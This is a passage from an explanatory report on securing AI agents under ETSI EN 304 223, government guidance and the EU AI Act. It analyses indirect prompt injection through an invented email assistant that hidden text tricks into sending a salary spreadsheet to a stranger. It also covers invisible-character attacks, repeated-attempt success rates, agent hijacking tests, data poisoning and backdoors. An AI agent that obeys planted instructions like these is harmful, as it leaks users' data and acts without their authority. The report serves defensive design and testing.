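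ETSI had already published the relevant provisions in its April 2025 specification, although Google had no legal duty to follow them. Provision 5.2.1-4.1, on checking and sanitising inputs, would have been the most useful. Block-lists can work well against invisible characters, which are limited in number, though they work badly against phrases. A few invisible characters have legitimate uses, such as in the flag emojis for England, Scotland and Wales, so the filter would need exceptions. It would stop this trick, and attackers would have to write their instructions in visible text, which a user has a chance of noticing. However, an invitation, like the planted support ticket, arrives after the stages at which ETSI requires these checks.

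Google both develops and deploys Gemini, so provision 5.1.3-2 would have required it to warn End-users about a threat that it could not resolve. But Google had declined to resolve this one, and read literally, the provision does not cover a threat that a Developer could resolve but chooses not to. Provision 5.3.1-2.1 is a better basis for a warning, because it requires System Operators to give users guidance on limitations and potential failure modes, whatever the reason for them.

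Logging under 5.4.2-1 would have helped an investigation only if Google had kept the invitation's original characters, because a log of the text as it appeared on screen would have lost the evidence. Provision 5.2.4-3 would have been of little relevance, as nobody had changed a system prompt. Provision 5.2.2-4 requires a clear policy for people who want to report vulnerabilities, but an organisation can comply fully and still decide not to act on a report like this one.

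## Limits on what AI agents may do with outside content

Because filters and training do not stop every planted instruction, an organisation also needs to limit what an AI agent can do when it follows one. Suppose an accountant's email assistant can read all incoming mail, open files and send mail. A stranger sends a message with hidden text telling the assistant to find the salary spreadsheet and email it to an outside address. When the accountant asks for a summary of new mail, the assistant reads the message and sends the spreadsheet. The attack works only if the assistant can read the stranger's text, open the file and send mail in the same task, so removing any one of those abilities stops it, even if the model tries to follow the hidden text.

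### Permissions and oversight in EN 304 223

Provision 5.1.2-6 allows an AI system permissions on other systems only "as required for functionality", and requires Developers and System Operators to assess the risks of those permissions. For example, if the assistant never needs to change the company's accounts, it should not be able to log in to the accounting software.

The email assistant has to read strangers' messages to summarise them, open files to find attachments and send mail to answer customers. Provision 5.1.2-6 allows each permission because it serves a function, but the danger comes from having all three at once. An organisation that assesses its risks well would notice the combination, but ETSI sets no limit on the risk it may then accept. The provision also does not mention changing a system's permissions according to what the system has just read.

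Permissions also tend to grow. Under 5.1.3-1.1, an organisation must repeat its threat modelling for risks that arise when someone adds or updates a setting, so it would have to do this when connecting the assistant to the payments system. The duty is less clear when nobody changes a setting but colleagues gradually start to trust the assistant's messages as if the accountant had written them.

Human oversight is mostly optional. Provision 5.1.4-1 recommends that Developers and System Operators build in the capability for it, and 5.1.4-2 recommends that Developers make outputs easy for people to assess. Only 5.1.4-3 contains "shall". It requires the organisation to design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures that reduce the risk through oversight "where human oversight is a risk control".

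A company can therefore let the assistant send mail unsupervised and still conform to these three provisions. But if its risk assessment relies on the accountant approving each message, the company must build and verify an approval step. A box showing only "Send this email?" would be hard to defend, since the accountant could not see the recipient or the attachments.

### Government guidance for agents

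ETSI wrote these provisions for AI systems in general, and none is specific to agents. Singapore's first guidelines were also general. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore released them on 15 October 2024 to promote security by design from planning to disposal, according to its *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). The agency has since written an addendum on agents.

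A paper by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and its French counterpart, ANSSI, applies an existing security approach, zero trust, to systems built on language models. Under zero trust, no user or program gets access merely because it is inside an organisation's network. For example, the company's file server would check each request from the email assistant instead of accepting it because the assistant works for the accountant. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) dates the paper to August 2025. A summary, ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), lists three of the paper's recommendations: limit access rights, make the system's decisions transparent and keep critical decisions under human supervision. The third goes further than provision 5.1.4-1, which recommends only that supervision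 be possible.

The most detailed government advice on agents is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA, the NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Their examples of excessive permission include an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

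Taken literally, this advice means the company could not use the accountant's assistant until someone removed its access to the salary files. EN 304 223 would allow that access if the company had assessed the risk and could show that the assistant needed the files. The joint guidance is stricter than the standard but has no more legal force.

The agencies also address when a system should check permissions. In one scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change. The agencies recommend checking authorisation at every request, issuing credentials for high-impact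 actions only when needed, and preventing agents from changing their own privileges.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval. This matters for prompt injection because text that can make an agent send a file can probably also make it treat that action as routine. The agencies want approval before high-impact actions and suggest classifying actions by likelihood, potential impact and reversibility.

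Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre published *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* in 2026 as advisory guidelines for public bodies, broadly aligned with EN 304 223. The guidelines ask whether a system's security architecture *enforces* the required level of oversight, including points where staff can intervene, "where the risk profile demands it". This is a useful question to put to a supplier, because a written policy that someone will check outgoing mail does not stop the software from sending it unchecked.

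### When privileges drop to those of the author

David C passes on a simple rule for deciding what the email assistant may do after reading a particular message, which none of these documents provides. It comes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a language model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. If several people wrote the text in the prompt, the model's privileges drop to those of the least trusted author.

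A stranger can put a message in front of the accountant, but cannot search the mailbox, open the company's files or send mail in the accountant's name. Once the assistant has read the stranger's message, it should not be able to do those things either:

| Permission | Before applying the rule | After reading a stranger's message |
|---|---|---|
| Show text to the accountant | Yes | Yes, as plain text |
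| Search other mail | Yes | No |
| Open files | Any file the accountant can open | No |
| Send mail | To anyone | No |
| Move or delete mail | Yes | No |

The displayed text has to be plain because an email program may load an image automatically, and the image's web address can carry stolen information to the attacker. A message from a colleague would lower the assistant's privileges less. For instance, the assistant could still open files on a shared drive if the colleague had access to them.

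Ordinary software has to enforce these limits, because a model that a stranger has misled cannot be relied on to follow them. The software also has to track what the prompt already contains. If an assistant opens a salary spreadsheet and then reads a stranger's message, removing its access to files is too late, because the salaries are already in the prompt. The designer can start a fresh prompt for the message, or block anything in the combined prompt from leaving the company.

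The rule has a cost in useful work. Suppose the accountant makes 12 requests in a day. Seven still work:

- summarise a stranger's message
- translate a stranger's message
- summarise a batch of unread mail already in the prompt
- suggest wording for a reply, which the accountant can copy
- send a message that the accountant has dictated
- open a budget that the accountant wrote
- email a named file to a named colleague without reading it

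Five do not:

- move newsletters to a folder
- file invoices from suppliers
- send the finance director a summary of a supplier's message
- answer a stranger's question using the company's files
- do what a conference organiser's message asks

The proportion lost, five out of 12, depends on this invented list, and someone who mainly wants summaries would lose much less. But the lost requests are the ones where the assistant reads something and then acts on it, which is the main reason to use an agent instead of a chatbot.

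### Design patterns that restore some of the lost tasks

The rule is restrictive because it treats the assistant as a single model that both reads and acts. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes six patterns for dividing the work so that a planted instruction has less influence. They are based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. Each pattern gives up some of the agent's flexibility.

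The action selector is the most restrictive. The model translates the accountant's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the result. It could open a supplier's latest message on the accountant's screen but could not summarise it. An instruction planted in the message has no effect on the model, because the model never reads it.

Under plan-then-execute, the model reads the user's request and makes a fixed list of actions before it reads anything else. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the request is "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", and the plan is to read the calendar and then email John Doe. A malicious calendar invitation cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the email's text.

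A fixed plan protects less when the actions in it are broad. For example, an assistant that organises files may commit to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. A planted instruction could still make it search for sensitive files and put them on a public network drive. The plan also has to specify which files the assistant can look for and where it can put them.

The map-reduce pattern suits large numbers of similar documents. To find a month's invoices, for example, the software gives each file to a separate copy of the model, which has no tools and may answer only yes or no. The software then collects the files marked yes. A malicious file can cause the model to mark it as an invoice, but it cannot affect the other files or make the assistant open anything else.

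The dual model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, extends this to longer answers. It uses a privileged model that plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. If the quarantined model finds a phone number in an email, the software stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model can have the software put VAR1 into a message without seeing its contents, so any instruction hidden there cannot reach it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a similar separation between agents that coordinate, read and act.

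In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes its plan as a program, which can include repeated steps and calls to quarantined models. The sixth pattern, context minimisation, removes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its final answer. This protects a public chatbot against attacks by its customers, but it matters little for the accountant, who has nothing to gain from attacking a personal assistant.

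### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in 2025, is the example that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give of code-then-execute. David C calls the work one of the first major publications on reducing prompt injection through design. Suppose the accountant asks for a summary of a supplier's latest message to go to the finance director. A program for this task might be:

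```
message = newest_mail(from_address=supplier)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", message)
send_mail(to=director, body=summary)
```

The privileged model writes these three lines from the accountant's request alone. Ordinary software then runs them in order. If the supplier's message contains an instruction to send the salary spreadsheet to a stranger, the instruction might affect the quarantined model's output, but that model has no tools, and no line of the program opens the spreadsheet.

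Fixing the program's steps beforehand does not help when the task itself involves sending private information. To answer a stranger's question from the company's files, the program has to open a file and send something to the stranger. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. A summary of a file carries the file's restrictions. Before each use of a tool, CaMeL checks those restrictions against rules written in advance. If only the accountant and the director may see the salary spreadsheet, CaMeL can refuse to send a stranger anything derived from it, even if the quarantined model has reworded it.

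This protection depends on someone setting the right rules for who may see each file. A folder wrongly marked as public would leak as easily as before. If the rules are too strict, the assistant will refuse legitimate requests or keep asking the accountant for permission. Tracking also cannot stop a supplier from planting a false statement in the summary, because the director is allowed to receive the supplier's words.

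Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assess the patterns by reasoning through cases and do not measure attack success rates. The lack of measurements is less of a weakness for the choice of actions than it would be for a filter, because the attacker's text never reaches the model that writes the plan, so even an adaptive attack cannot alter the plan. The software that enforces this separation could still contain mistakes. The patterns' effect on usefulness is harder to settle by reasoning, because only trials can show how often a model writes a workable plan for mail it has not seen.

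Applied to the accountant's five lost tasks, these designs restore three:

| Lost task | How to restore it | What a planted instruction could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Move newsletters | A separate model answers yes or no for each message | Get its own message wrongly moved or left in place |
| File suppliers' invoices | A separate model answers yes or no for each attachment | Get a false invoice filed |
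| Send the director a summary | Fix the recipient and steps in advance | Change the summary |
| Answer a stranger from company files | Check where the data may go, and ask the accountant if the rules do not allow it | Influence which information the assistant looks for |
| Do what an organiser's message asks | Ask the accountant to approve each action | Propose harmful actions |

The assistant can now complete 10 of the 12 tasks without asking the accountant, compared with 7 under the strict rule. The designer has to consider what happens after the assistant's first action. Filing a false invoice is a tolerable risk if a person checks invoices before paying them, but not if another agent pays everything in the folder.

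Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it very unlikely that an email and calendar assistant's choice and order of actions should depend on untrusted data. That seems too optimistic, because people often want help with messages that ask them to do something, such as send a short biography and complete a form. The user could restate the sender's requests as direct instructions, which would allow a fixed plan, but the user would then be doing part of the assistant's job.

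### Approval fatigue

Asking the accountant to confirm every action would restore all 12 tasks without any of these designs. The main objection is that people stop reading confirmation requests when nearly all of them are harmless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

If the assistant asks before every email, opened file and folder change, the accountant might see 40 requests a day, or 10,000 in a working year of 250 days. If one of them is malicious, the accountant has to notice it among 9,999 that deserve approval. Spending ten seconds on each request would also take nearly 28 hours a year. If the assistant asks only about the last two tasks in the table, and each comes up once a day and needs one approval, the accountant sees 500 requests a year.

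Exempting mail to colleagues would cut the number further, and such mail cannot directly send data outside the company. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker might instead want the assistant to ask a colleague to approve a sensitive action or ignore a security alert. That request would look more convincing coming from the accountant's address than from a stranger's. The exemption is safer if it covers only messages that the accountant dictated.

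Even an accountant who reads a draft reply carefully cannot see invisible characters. Characters like those that carried instructions into Gemini can also carry stolen information out in the reply, so software should remove them before asking the accountant to approve it. The software can also show the full list of recipients and attachments, and identify the message that led to the request. Much of this is impractical when the accountant is using a voice assistant while driving, so a designer might block the riskiest actions until the accountant is back at a desk.

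Some actions do not need advance approval because the accountant can undo them. The assistant can move newsletters freely if the accountant can move them back, and it can keep deleted mail in a folder for 30 days instead of erasing it. But the accountant cannot recall an emailed salary spreadsheet once a stranger has opened it. Delaying emails by a few minutes helps only if someone notices the problem in that time.

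Approval fatigue also affects how an organisation should read provision 5.1.4-3, which requires it to verify the technical measures behind oversight if oversight is one of its risk controls. Showing that the confirmation box appears is weak evidence that it reduces risk. A better test would be to slip some harmless imitations of malicious requests into the accountant's normal work and count how many the accountant rejects. ETSI does not require this test or set a pass mark, but a company whose staff approved 18 out of 20 such requests could hardly call their approval an effective control.

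## Testing whether a system meets the requirements

An assessor checking the accountant's email assistant against EN 304 223 could ask for a document, such as the risk assessment of the assistant's permissions. They could check that staff follow a process, for example by picking one software update and asking for its test results. They could also attack the assistant and see whether it sends the salary spreadsheet to a stranger. Only the attack tests the assistant itself, and few provisions of the standard clearly call for that kind of test.

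### Documents, processes and attacks

ETSI does not sort its provisions by the evidence they need, but the wording usually makes it clear what an assessor would look at first:

| Provision | Verb | Duty | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.4-2 | Shall | Document where public training data came from | Document |
| 5.2.3-2 | Shall | Justify in writing the use of a poorly documented model | Document |
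| 5.2.2-4 | Shall | Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy | Document |
| 5.2.5-1 | Shall | Test every released model, application and system as part of a security assessment | Process |
| 5.2.5-2 | Shall | Test the system before deployment, with the Developer's support | Process |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Should | Use independent security testers with relevant skills | Process |
| 5.2.5-3 | Should | Share test findings with System Operators | Process |
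| 5.4.1-2 | Should | Repeat security testing after a major update | Process |
| 5.2.5-4 | Should | Check that outputs do not let people reverse engineer the model or its training data | Attack |
| 5.2.5-4.1 | Should | Check that outputs do not give users unintended influence over the system | Attack |
| 5.2.2-2 | Shall | Apply controls against attacks through the API | Attack |
| 5.1.2-2 | Shall | Design and build the system to withstand attacks | Attack |

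Provisions 5.2.5-1 and 5.2.5-2 require tests but do not require the system to pass them. A Developer has still tested its chatbot even if the chatbot followed 19 of 20 planted instructions. The result matters only under other provisions, such as the duty to withstand attacks in 5.1.2-2 or the duty to manage risks in 5.1.3-1. The System Operator may never see the result, because 5.2.5-3 only recommends sharing it, but must be told about any threat that the Developer cannot resolve.

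Provision 5.2.5-4.1 comes closest to recommending a test for prompt injection, but it covers only unintended influence by "System Operators or End-users". A stranger who hides text in an email is usually neither. Read literally, the provision covers a user who manipulates a chatbot directly, but not the indirect prompt injection that ETSI names in its introduction.

Independent testers were easier to find in 2026 than in 2025. DSIT counted 66 providers of AI security services in the UK in 2025 and 111 in 2026. In its survey of 50 of them, penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, was among the three most common services for almost every part of the Code. DSIT found that AI security services tend to be less standardised than those for ordinary software, so two companies that buy an "AI penetration test" may get very different amounts of work.

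### The conformance specification

ETSI's TS 104 216, *Conformance assessment for AI*, is meant to supply this missing detail. EN 304 223 describes it as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the standard's provisions, as though it already existed in December 2025, but a month later techUK reported that it was still in development. ETSI may have finished it since. It was not among the four documents featured in July 2026 on *TC SAI*, the responsible committee's web page, but that page shows only a selection, so the absence is weak evidence that it is unfinished. Either way, ETSI lists TS 104 216 as an informative reference, and an organisation can claim conformity with the standard without using it.

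ETSI's earlier work on connected consumer devices, such as cameras and smart speakers, gives some idea of what the specification could contain. TS 103 701 sets out test cases for the provisions of EN 303 645, the security standard for those devices. An assessor compares the manufacturer's description of the design with the requirement, then checks whether the device matches the description. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* looks for parallels between that method and the conformity assessment in the EU's AI Act, then a proposal.

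Checking the description would work equally well for AI. Examining the product is harder because a language model may ignore a planted instruction 99 times and follow it on the hundredth, whereas a camera either has a default password or does not. A test case for a model therefore needs to specify how many attempts to make and how many failures to tolerate. In December 2025 the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, notified several other standards bodies that it had begun a technical report on security evaluation methods for AI agents.

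### Attack success rate and repeated attempts

Testers usually measure the attack success rate, either per attempt or per attacked task. The two rates can differ widely. If an attacker attacks each of ten tasks 100 times and succeeds once on each, the success rate is 1% per attempt and 100% per task.

Attackers can usually try again, because sending another email costs almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

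P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

A defence that stops 99% of attempts sounds strong, but someone who sends 100 malicious emails would probably get through.

The formula overstates the danger when p is an average over tasks of different difficulty, because many of the successful attacks may come from a few easy tasks, while attacks on other tasks never succeed however often the attacker tries. It understates the danger when attackers learn from their failures, because the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first.

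### The US tests of agent hijacking

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US AI Safety Institute in January 2025, demonstrates both effects. The institute is part of NIST and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its term "agent hijacking" means indirect prompt injection against an AI agent. The institute tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated workplaces in which an agent reads emails, files and other data to complete a user's task. Some of that data contains a planted instruction to do something else.

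The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. The institute then worked with specialists from its UK counterpart to write new attacks for this agent. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks that the specialists had not used to develop it. Both tests used the same model, so an assessor who stopped after the first would have understated the risk by a factor of about seven.

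The institute also repeated its attacks, because a language model's output is partly random and the same text can produce different responses. Across five malicious goals, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts.

If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. Both figures would fit if the attack never worked in 20% of cases and worked about 71% of the time in the rest (0.8 × 0.71 ≈ 0.57). The real pattern was probably more complicated, but the average clearly leaves out large differences between cases. The institute recommended reporting results separately for each malicious goal, which also lets a reader distinguish an attack that sends a harmless email from one that runs the attacker's program.

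### Public competitions and developers' own figures

Competitions supply more attackers than any single laboratory can. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al.) describes one of the largest, held in early 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their stated policies across 44 scenarios, and succeeded more than 60,000 times, or in about 3.3% of attempts. When the researchers turned the strongest attacks into a test for other models, nearly all of the agents broke most of the policies within 10 to 100 attempts.

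The 3.3% and the rates that Dziemian and colleagues reported from the later competition do not show whether agents as a group improved or got worse, because the competitions had different goals, participants and rules. A success rate can also fall without any agent becoming safer, for example when a participant submits 50 slight variations on a failed idea.

Figures from developers' system cards, the reports that they publish with new models, are just as hard to compare. Three results for Anthropic's models, all mentioned earlier, show how much the number of attempts matters. The last column uses the formula to estimate what each result would be after 100 attempts:

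| Model and setting | Published success rate | Attempts allowed | Estimate for 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, public competition | 0.5% | 1 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's test | 2.0% | 15 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface with safeguards | 57.1% | 200 | 35% |

The published rates make Opus 4.5 look the safest and Opus 4.6 more than 100 times worse. When the rates are adjusted to the same number of attempts, Opus 5 looks the safest and the other two are fairly close. But the adjusted estimates assume that attempts are independent, and they do not account for differences in the attackers' skill or the difficulty of their goals. The agents' tasks also matter, because an agent that operates a whole graphical interface gives an attacker more opportunities than one that only reads documents.

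Other developers' measurements also differ. OpenAI reported the share of GPT-Red's attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6, whereas Google DeepMind counted the scenarios in which at least one attack on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded, with Google's safeguards outside the model turned off. To compare these models, a buyer would need one tester to attack all of them with the same goals, tools and number of attempts, and with the safeguards the buyer plans to use turned on.

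### A pass mark for provision 5.1.2-2

An organisation can make the duty to "withstand" attacks much less vague by defining its own test before testing begins. For the accountant's assistant, the testers could set up a copy with an invented mailbox and salary spreadsheet. They would write 30 ordinary requests, such as "summarise my new mail", and for each request plant a malicious message among the emails the assistant reads. An attack succeeds if the assistant sends a message, or opens a web address, that the accountant's request did not call for. This definition also covers an assistant that encodes the salaries before leaking them.

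The pass mark should follow from what the company can tolerate. Suppose it decides that an attacker who sends 100 messages should have no more than a 5% chance of success. Solving 1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 gives p = 0.051%, or about one success in 1,950 attempts. Even an assistant that was worse than this might resist a short test by luck. To be 95% confident that it is not worse, the testers need enough attempts, n, that an assistant exactly at the limit would resist all of them only 5% of the time:

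(1 − 0.00051)^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 5,840

The company could therefore require 200 attempts for each of the 30 requests, or 6,000 in total, with no successes. Participants in the competition reported by Dziemian and colleagues made an average of almost 600 attempts each, so 6,000 is about as many as ten of them made. If the company instead tried 20 well-known injections and all of them failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

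The 95% figure applies only to attacks like those in the test. If the testers use old attacks, 6,000 failures are little evidence that a new one would fail, as the US results showed. The testers should therefore know how the assistant works and be free to change their attacks after each failure. They should include people as well as software, because people succeeded in more scenarios than automated search did in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

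Testers can check the limits around the model with less work by replacing the model with a short program that always does what the attacker wants, then checking whether the surrounding software stops it. If the assistant is supposed to lose access to files after reading a stranger's message, the program requests a file and the software should refuse. Ordinary software usually behaves the same way every time, so a few dozen attempts that cover each tool and permission can reveal more than thousands of attempts to mislead the model. This test is suitable if 5.1.2-2 is read as requiring a system to remain safe after its model fails. It does not detect harm done through permitted actions, such as a false statement in a summary.

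Assessors could also set pass marks for the other kinds of evidence. For provision 5.2.4-2, an assessor could pick 100 public documents at random from the training dataset and ask the Developer where each came from and how the model uses it. A Developer that could answer for only 60 would have a poor record, however good its written policy was. This test would not show whether any of the documents were poisoned. Assessors could not set a comparable pass mark for hidden functions, because no number of failed guesses at a trigger comes close to covering all the possible triggers.

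### Continuous auditing

A test result applies to one version of a system on one date. When ETSI (2026) announced a new specification, TS 104 008, on 27 January 2026, it argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for AI systems that developers update and retrain. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), the specification itself, describes a general method for checking an AI system against any set of requirements, so a company could use it with EN 304 223. It comes from ETSI's committee on testing methods and does not mention EN 304 223, which a different committee wrote.

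The company first compiles its requirements. Where they conflict, law takes priority over harmonised standards, which take priority over industry practice and internal policies. To turn the requirements into measurements, the company then names the qualities that matter, such as privacy or robustness, and lists the risks to each. For each risk, it writes a requirement with a metric and usually a threshold. Finally, it specifies how software will take the measurement, how often, and how long to keep the evidence.

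The inputs are the results of earlier assessments, data that the AI system uses or produces, and the measuring tools. Evidence can come from logs, model parameters, data samples, test results and incident reports. Some measurements only need software to read a log, while others need a full set of tests. For those, ETSI refers to its separate report, *AI Testing; Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), which has clauses on assessing information security, safeguards against exploitation and security from vulnerabilities.

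TS 104 008 gives an invented example of an assistant that summarises support tickets and might reveal personal data. The company decides that no more than 0.5% of outputs and log entries may contain names, email addresses or similar details. Software scans for them every week and whenever the company deploys a new version. In one month it finds them in 0.3%, so the system passes.

The company chose the 0.5% limit itself, because with a limit of zero the system would have failed whenever the scanner mistook harmless text for personal data. TS 104 008 sets no such thresholds, but requires the company to justify its own by the system's use and risks. An outside auditor, if there is one, can verify or formally accept the company's choices. In a self-assessment, the company designs the test, runs it and records the result.

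New assessments can start on a schedule or after a planned event, such as a system update. They can also start in response to a problem, such as a fall in performance, a security anomaly or a large change in the data. In ETSI's second example, a company forecasts sales and checks every day whether current data still resembles the training data. It uses the population stability index, which sorts data into groups and compares the share in each group now, a, with the share in the training data, b:

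PSI = Σ (a − b) ln(a/b)

The index is zero when the data are identical, and the company sets a limit of 0.20. When the index reaches 0.27, the system's status changes to temporarily non-conformant, and the company has eight days to retrain the model and adjust how it prepares the data.

This index can detect changes in customers' habits, but not poisoning by a careful attacker. If poisoned records raised one group's share of the data from 1% to 1.1%, the index would rise by only about 0.0001, far below the limit. A company that relied on it to detect data poisoning would keep reporting that the system met the requirements.

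Ordinary monitoring is also a poor measure of resistance to prompt injection. An assistant might handle a million genuine emails without incident because nobody has attacked it yet. The company therefore has to include attacks in the measurement, for example by running the 6,000 attempts against each new version. It should also repeat the tests when attackers improve, even if the assistant has not changed. ETSI's examples of triggers do not include the publication of a new attack, although the category for emerging risks is broad enough to cover it. TS 104 008 also calls for a high degree of automation, which makes it easy to rerun old attacks but harder to involve the people who invent new ones.

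An assessment can include the current status of a supplier's component. For example, the software of a bank that rents a chatbot could automatically check the supplier's latest results, so that a failed test immediately affected the bank's own status. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which a certification body could renew or revoke as new evidence arrived. Both depend on evidence that the assessed company provides and on metrics that can detect the attack.

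### What buyers can learn from a certificate

Private certification already exists, mostly for organisations and their processes. The best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI. An accredited certification body examines the organisation, normally issues a certificate for three years and returns for yearly checks. TS 104 008 distinguishes management systems, which deal with the broad processes around AI, from its own method, which assesses the AI system itself.

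The *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), from an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, is a list more specific to security. It contains 243 controls in 18 areas and covers threats such as data poisoning. Suppliers can answer a questionnaire based on the matrix and publish their answers in the alliance's public register. These self-assessments are convenient for comparing suppliers, but the answers are the supplier's own. A higher level of the alliance's programme also involves certification by an outside body.

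Newer schemes focus more on the product. In October 2026, the British Standards Institution launched three, covering high-risk biometric systems, the performance of large language models and the management of product risks (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). A performance certificate could help a buyer who doubts a supplier's accuracy figures, but a model with a backdoor can still perform well.

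A management certificate supports limited conclusions about the three threats:

| Threat | What the certificate can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The organisation has a process for recording where its data came from | Whether poisoned documents entered the training data |
| Hidden functions | It has a process for dealing with suppliers | Whether the supplied model responds to a trigger |
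| Indirect prompt injection | It has a process for testing its AI systems | How often attacks succeed, and after how many attempts |

These conclusions also depend on the certificate's scope. A company may have certified the department that builds its fraud detection software but not the one that sells its email assistant. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it can also leave out listed controls if it explains why, so a buyer should ask for the statement of applicability, which records those choices.

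Processes still matter because a supplier that keeps good records can respond faster when someone reports a poisoned website, and one that tests every release is more likely to notice when an update makes its product easier to attack. For hidden functions, no test can rule out a trigger, so a supplier's care in choosing and tracking models may be among the best evidence available.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (DSIT, 2025) set out the obstacles to a trusted market for independent AI assessment and considered ways to raise the quality of assessment. Until assessors share a common test, a buyer has to ask how a system was tested. For the email assistant, the buyer needs to know which version the testers attacked, which safeguards were on, what the testers knew about the design, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. A supplier may be unable to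 provide this information even if it holds every certificate described here.

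## European Union law on the security of AI systems

The EU's AI Act legally requires some security measures for AI. Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems and Article 55 to the most capable general-purpose models. Neither mentions indirect prompt injection by name. In December 2026, only the duties for models were in force, because the EU had postponed those for high-risk systems.

### What Article 15(5) covers

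An AI system can be high-risk in two ways, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026. It can be a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. A tool that ranks CVs is therefore normally high-risk, while an accountant's email assistant normally isn't.

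The text of the provision is in the European Commission's *Article 15*. Under paragraph 5, high-risk systems must be resilient when "unauthorised third parties" exploit vulnerabilities to change the systems' use, output or performance. The paragraph then lists weaknesses specific to AI:

| Term in Article 15(5) | What it covers | Closest of the three threats |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulated training data | Data poisoning |
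| Model poisoning | Manipulated pre-trained components used in training | Hidden functions |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to make the model err | Indirect prompt injection, arguably |
| Confidentiality attacks | Not defined | None directly |
| Model flaws | Not defined | Possibly any of them |

The provider (the company that sells the system under its own name) must include measures against these "where appropriate". The law firm Lewis Silkin sees an element of proportionality in the paragraph. For example, a provider that trains a CV tool only on its own checked archive may need less protection against poisoning than one that trains on scraped web pages. But "where appropriate" qualifies only the list of measures, not the general duty to be resilient.

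The Act also requires the technical solutions to be appropriate to "the relevant circumstances and the risks", without mentioning cost or the provider's own tolerance for risk. EN 304 223 lets System Operators consider both. A provider could still argue that cost is a relevant circumstance.

Indirect prompt injection fits the general duty well. For example, a job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV is allowed to submit the CV but has no authority to change how the system scores it. The attack exploits the model's inability to separate instructions from data.

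The list is a less certain basis. An undeserved recommendation is a mistake from the recruiter's point of view, so the hidden text could count as an input "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". However, researchers usually use "adversarial example" more narrowly, for inputs such as an image with a few altered pixels. A provider might also argue that a model obeying an instruction has made no mistake. That argument probably fails, because the measures "shall include" those on the list, which leaves room for others. Spain's AI supervisory agency similarly warns readers of its non-binding guide to Article 15 not to treat the guide's catalogue of threats as closed (AESIA, 2025).

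Hidden functions are harder to classify. If a company fine-tunes a backdoored model, that model is a pre-trained component used in training. If the company deploys the model unchanged, it does no training, so the phrase "used in training" fits badly. The backdoor would then have to count as a model flaw or come under the general duty.

Paragraph 4 covers accidents and requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine learning researchers often use "robustness" for both accidents and deliberate attacks. A test report on robustness may therefore cover only one of the two legal duties.

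### How a standard creates a presumption of conformity

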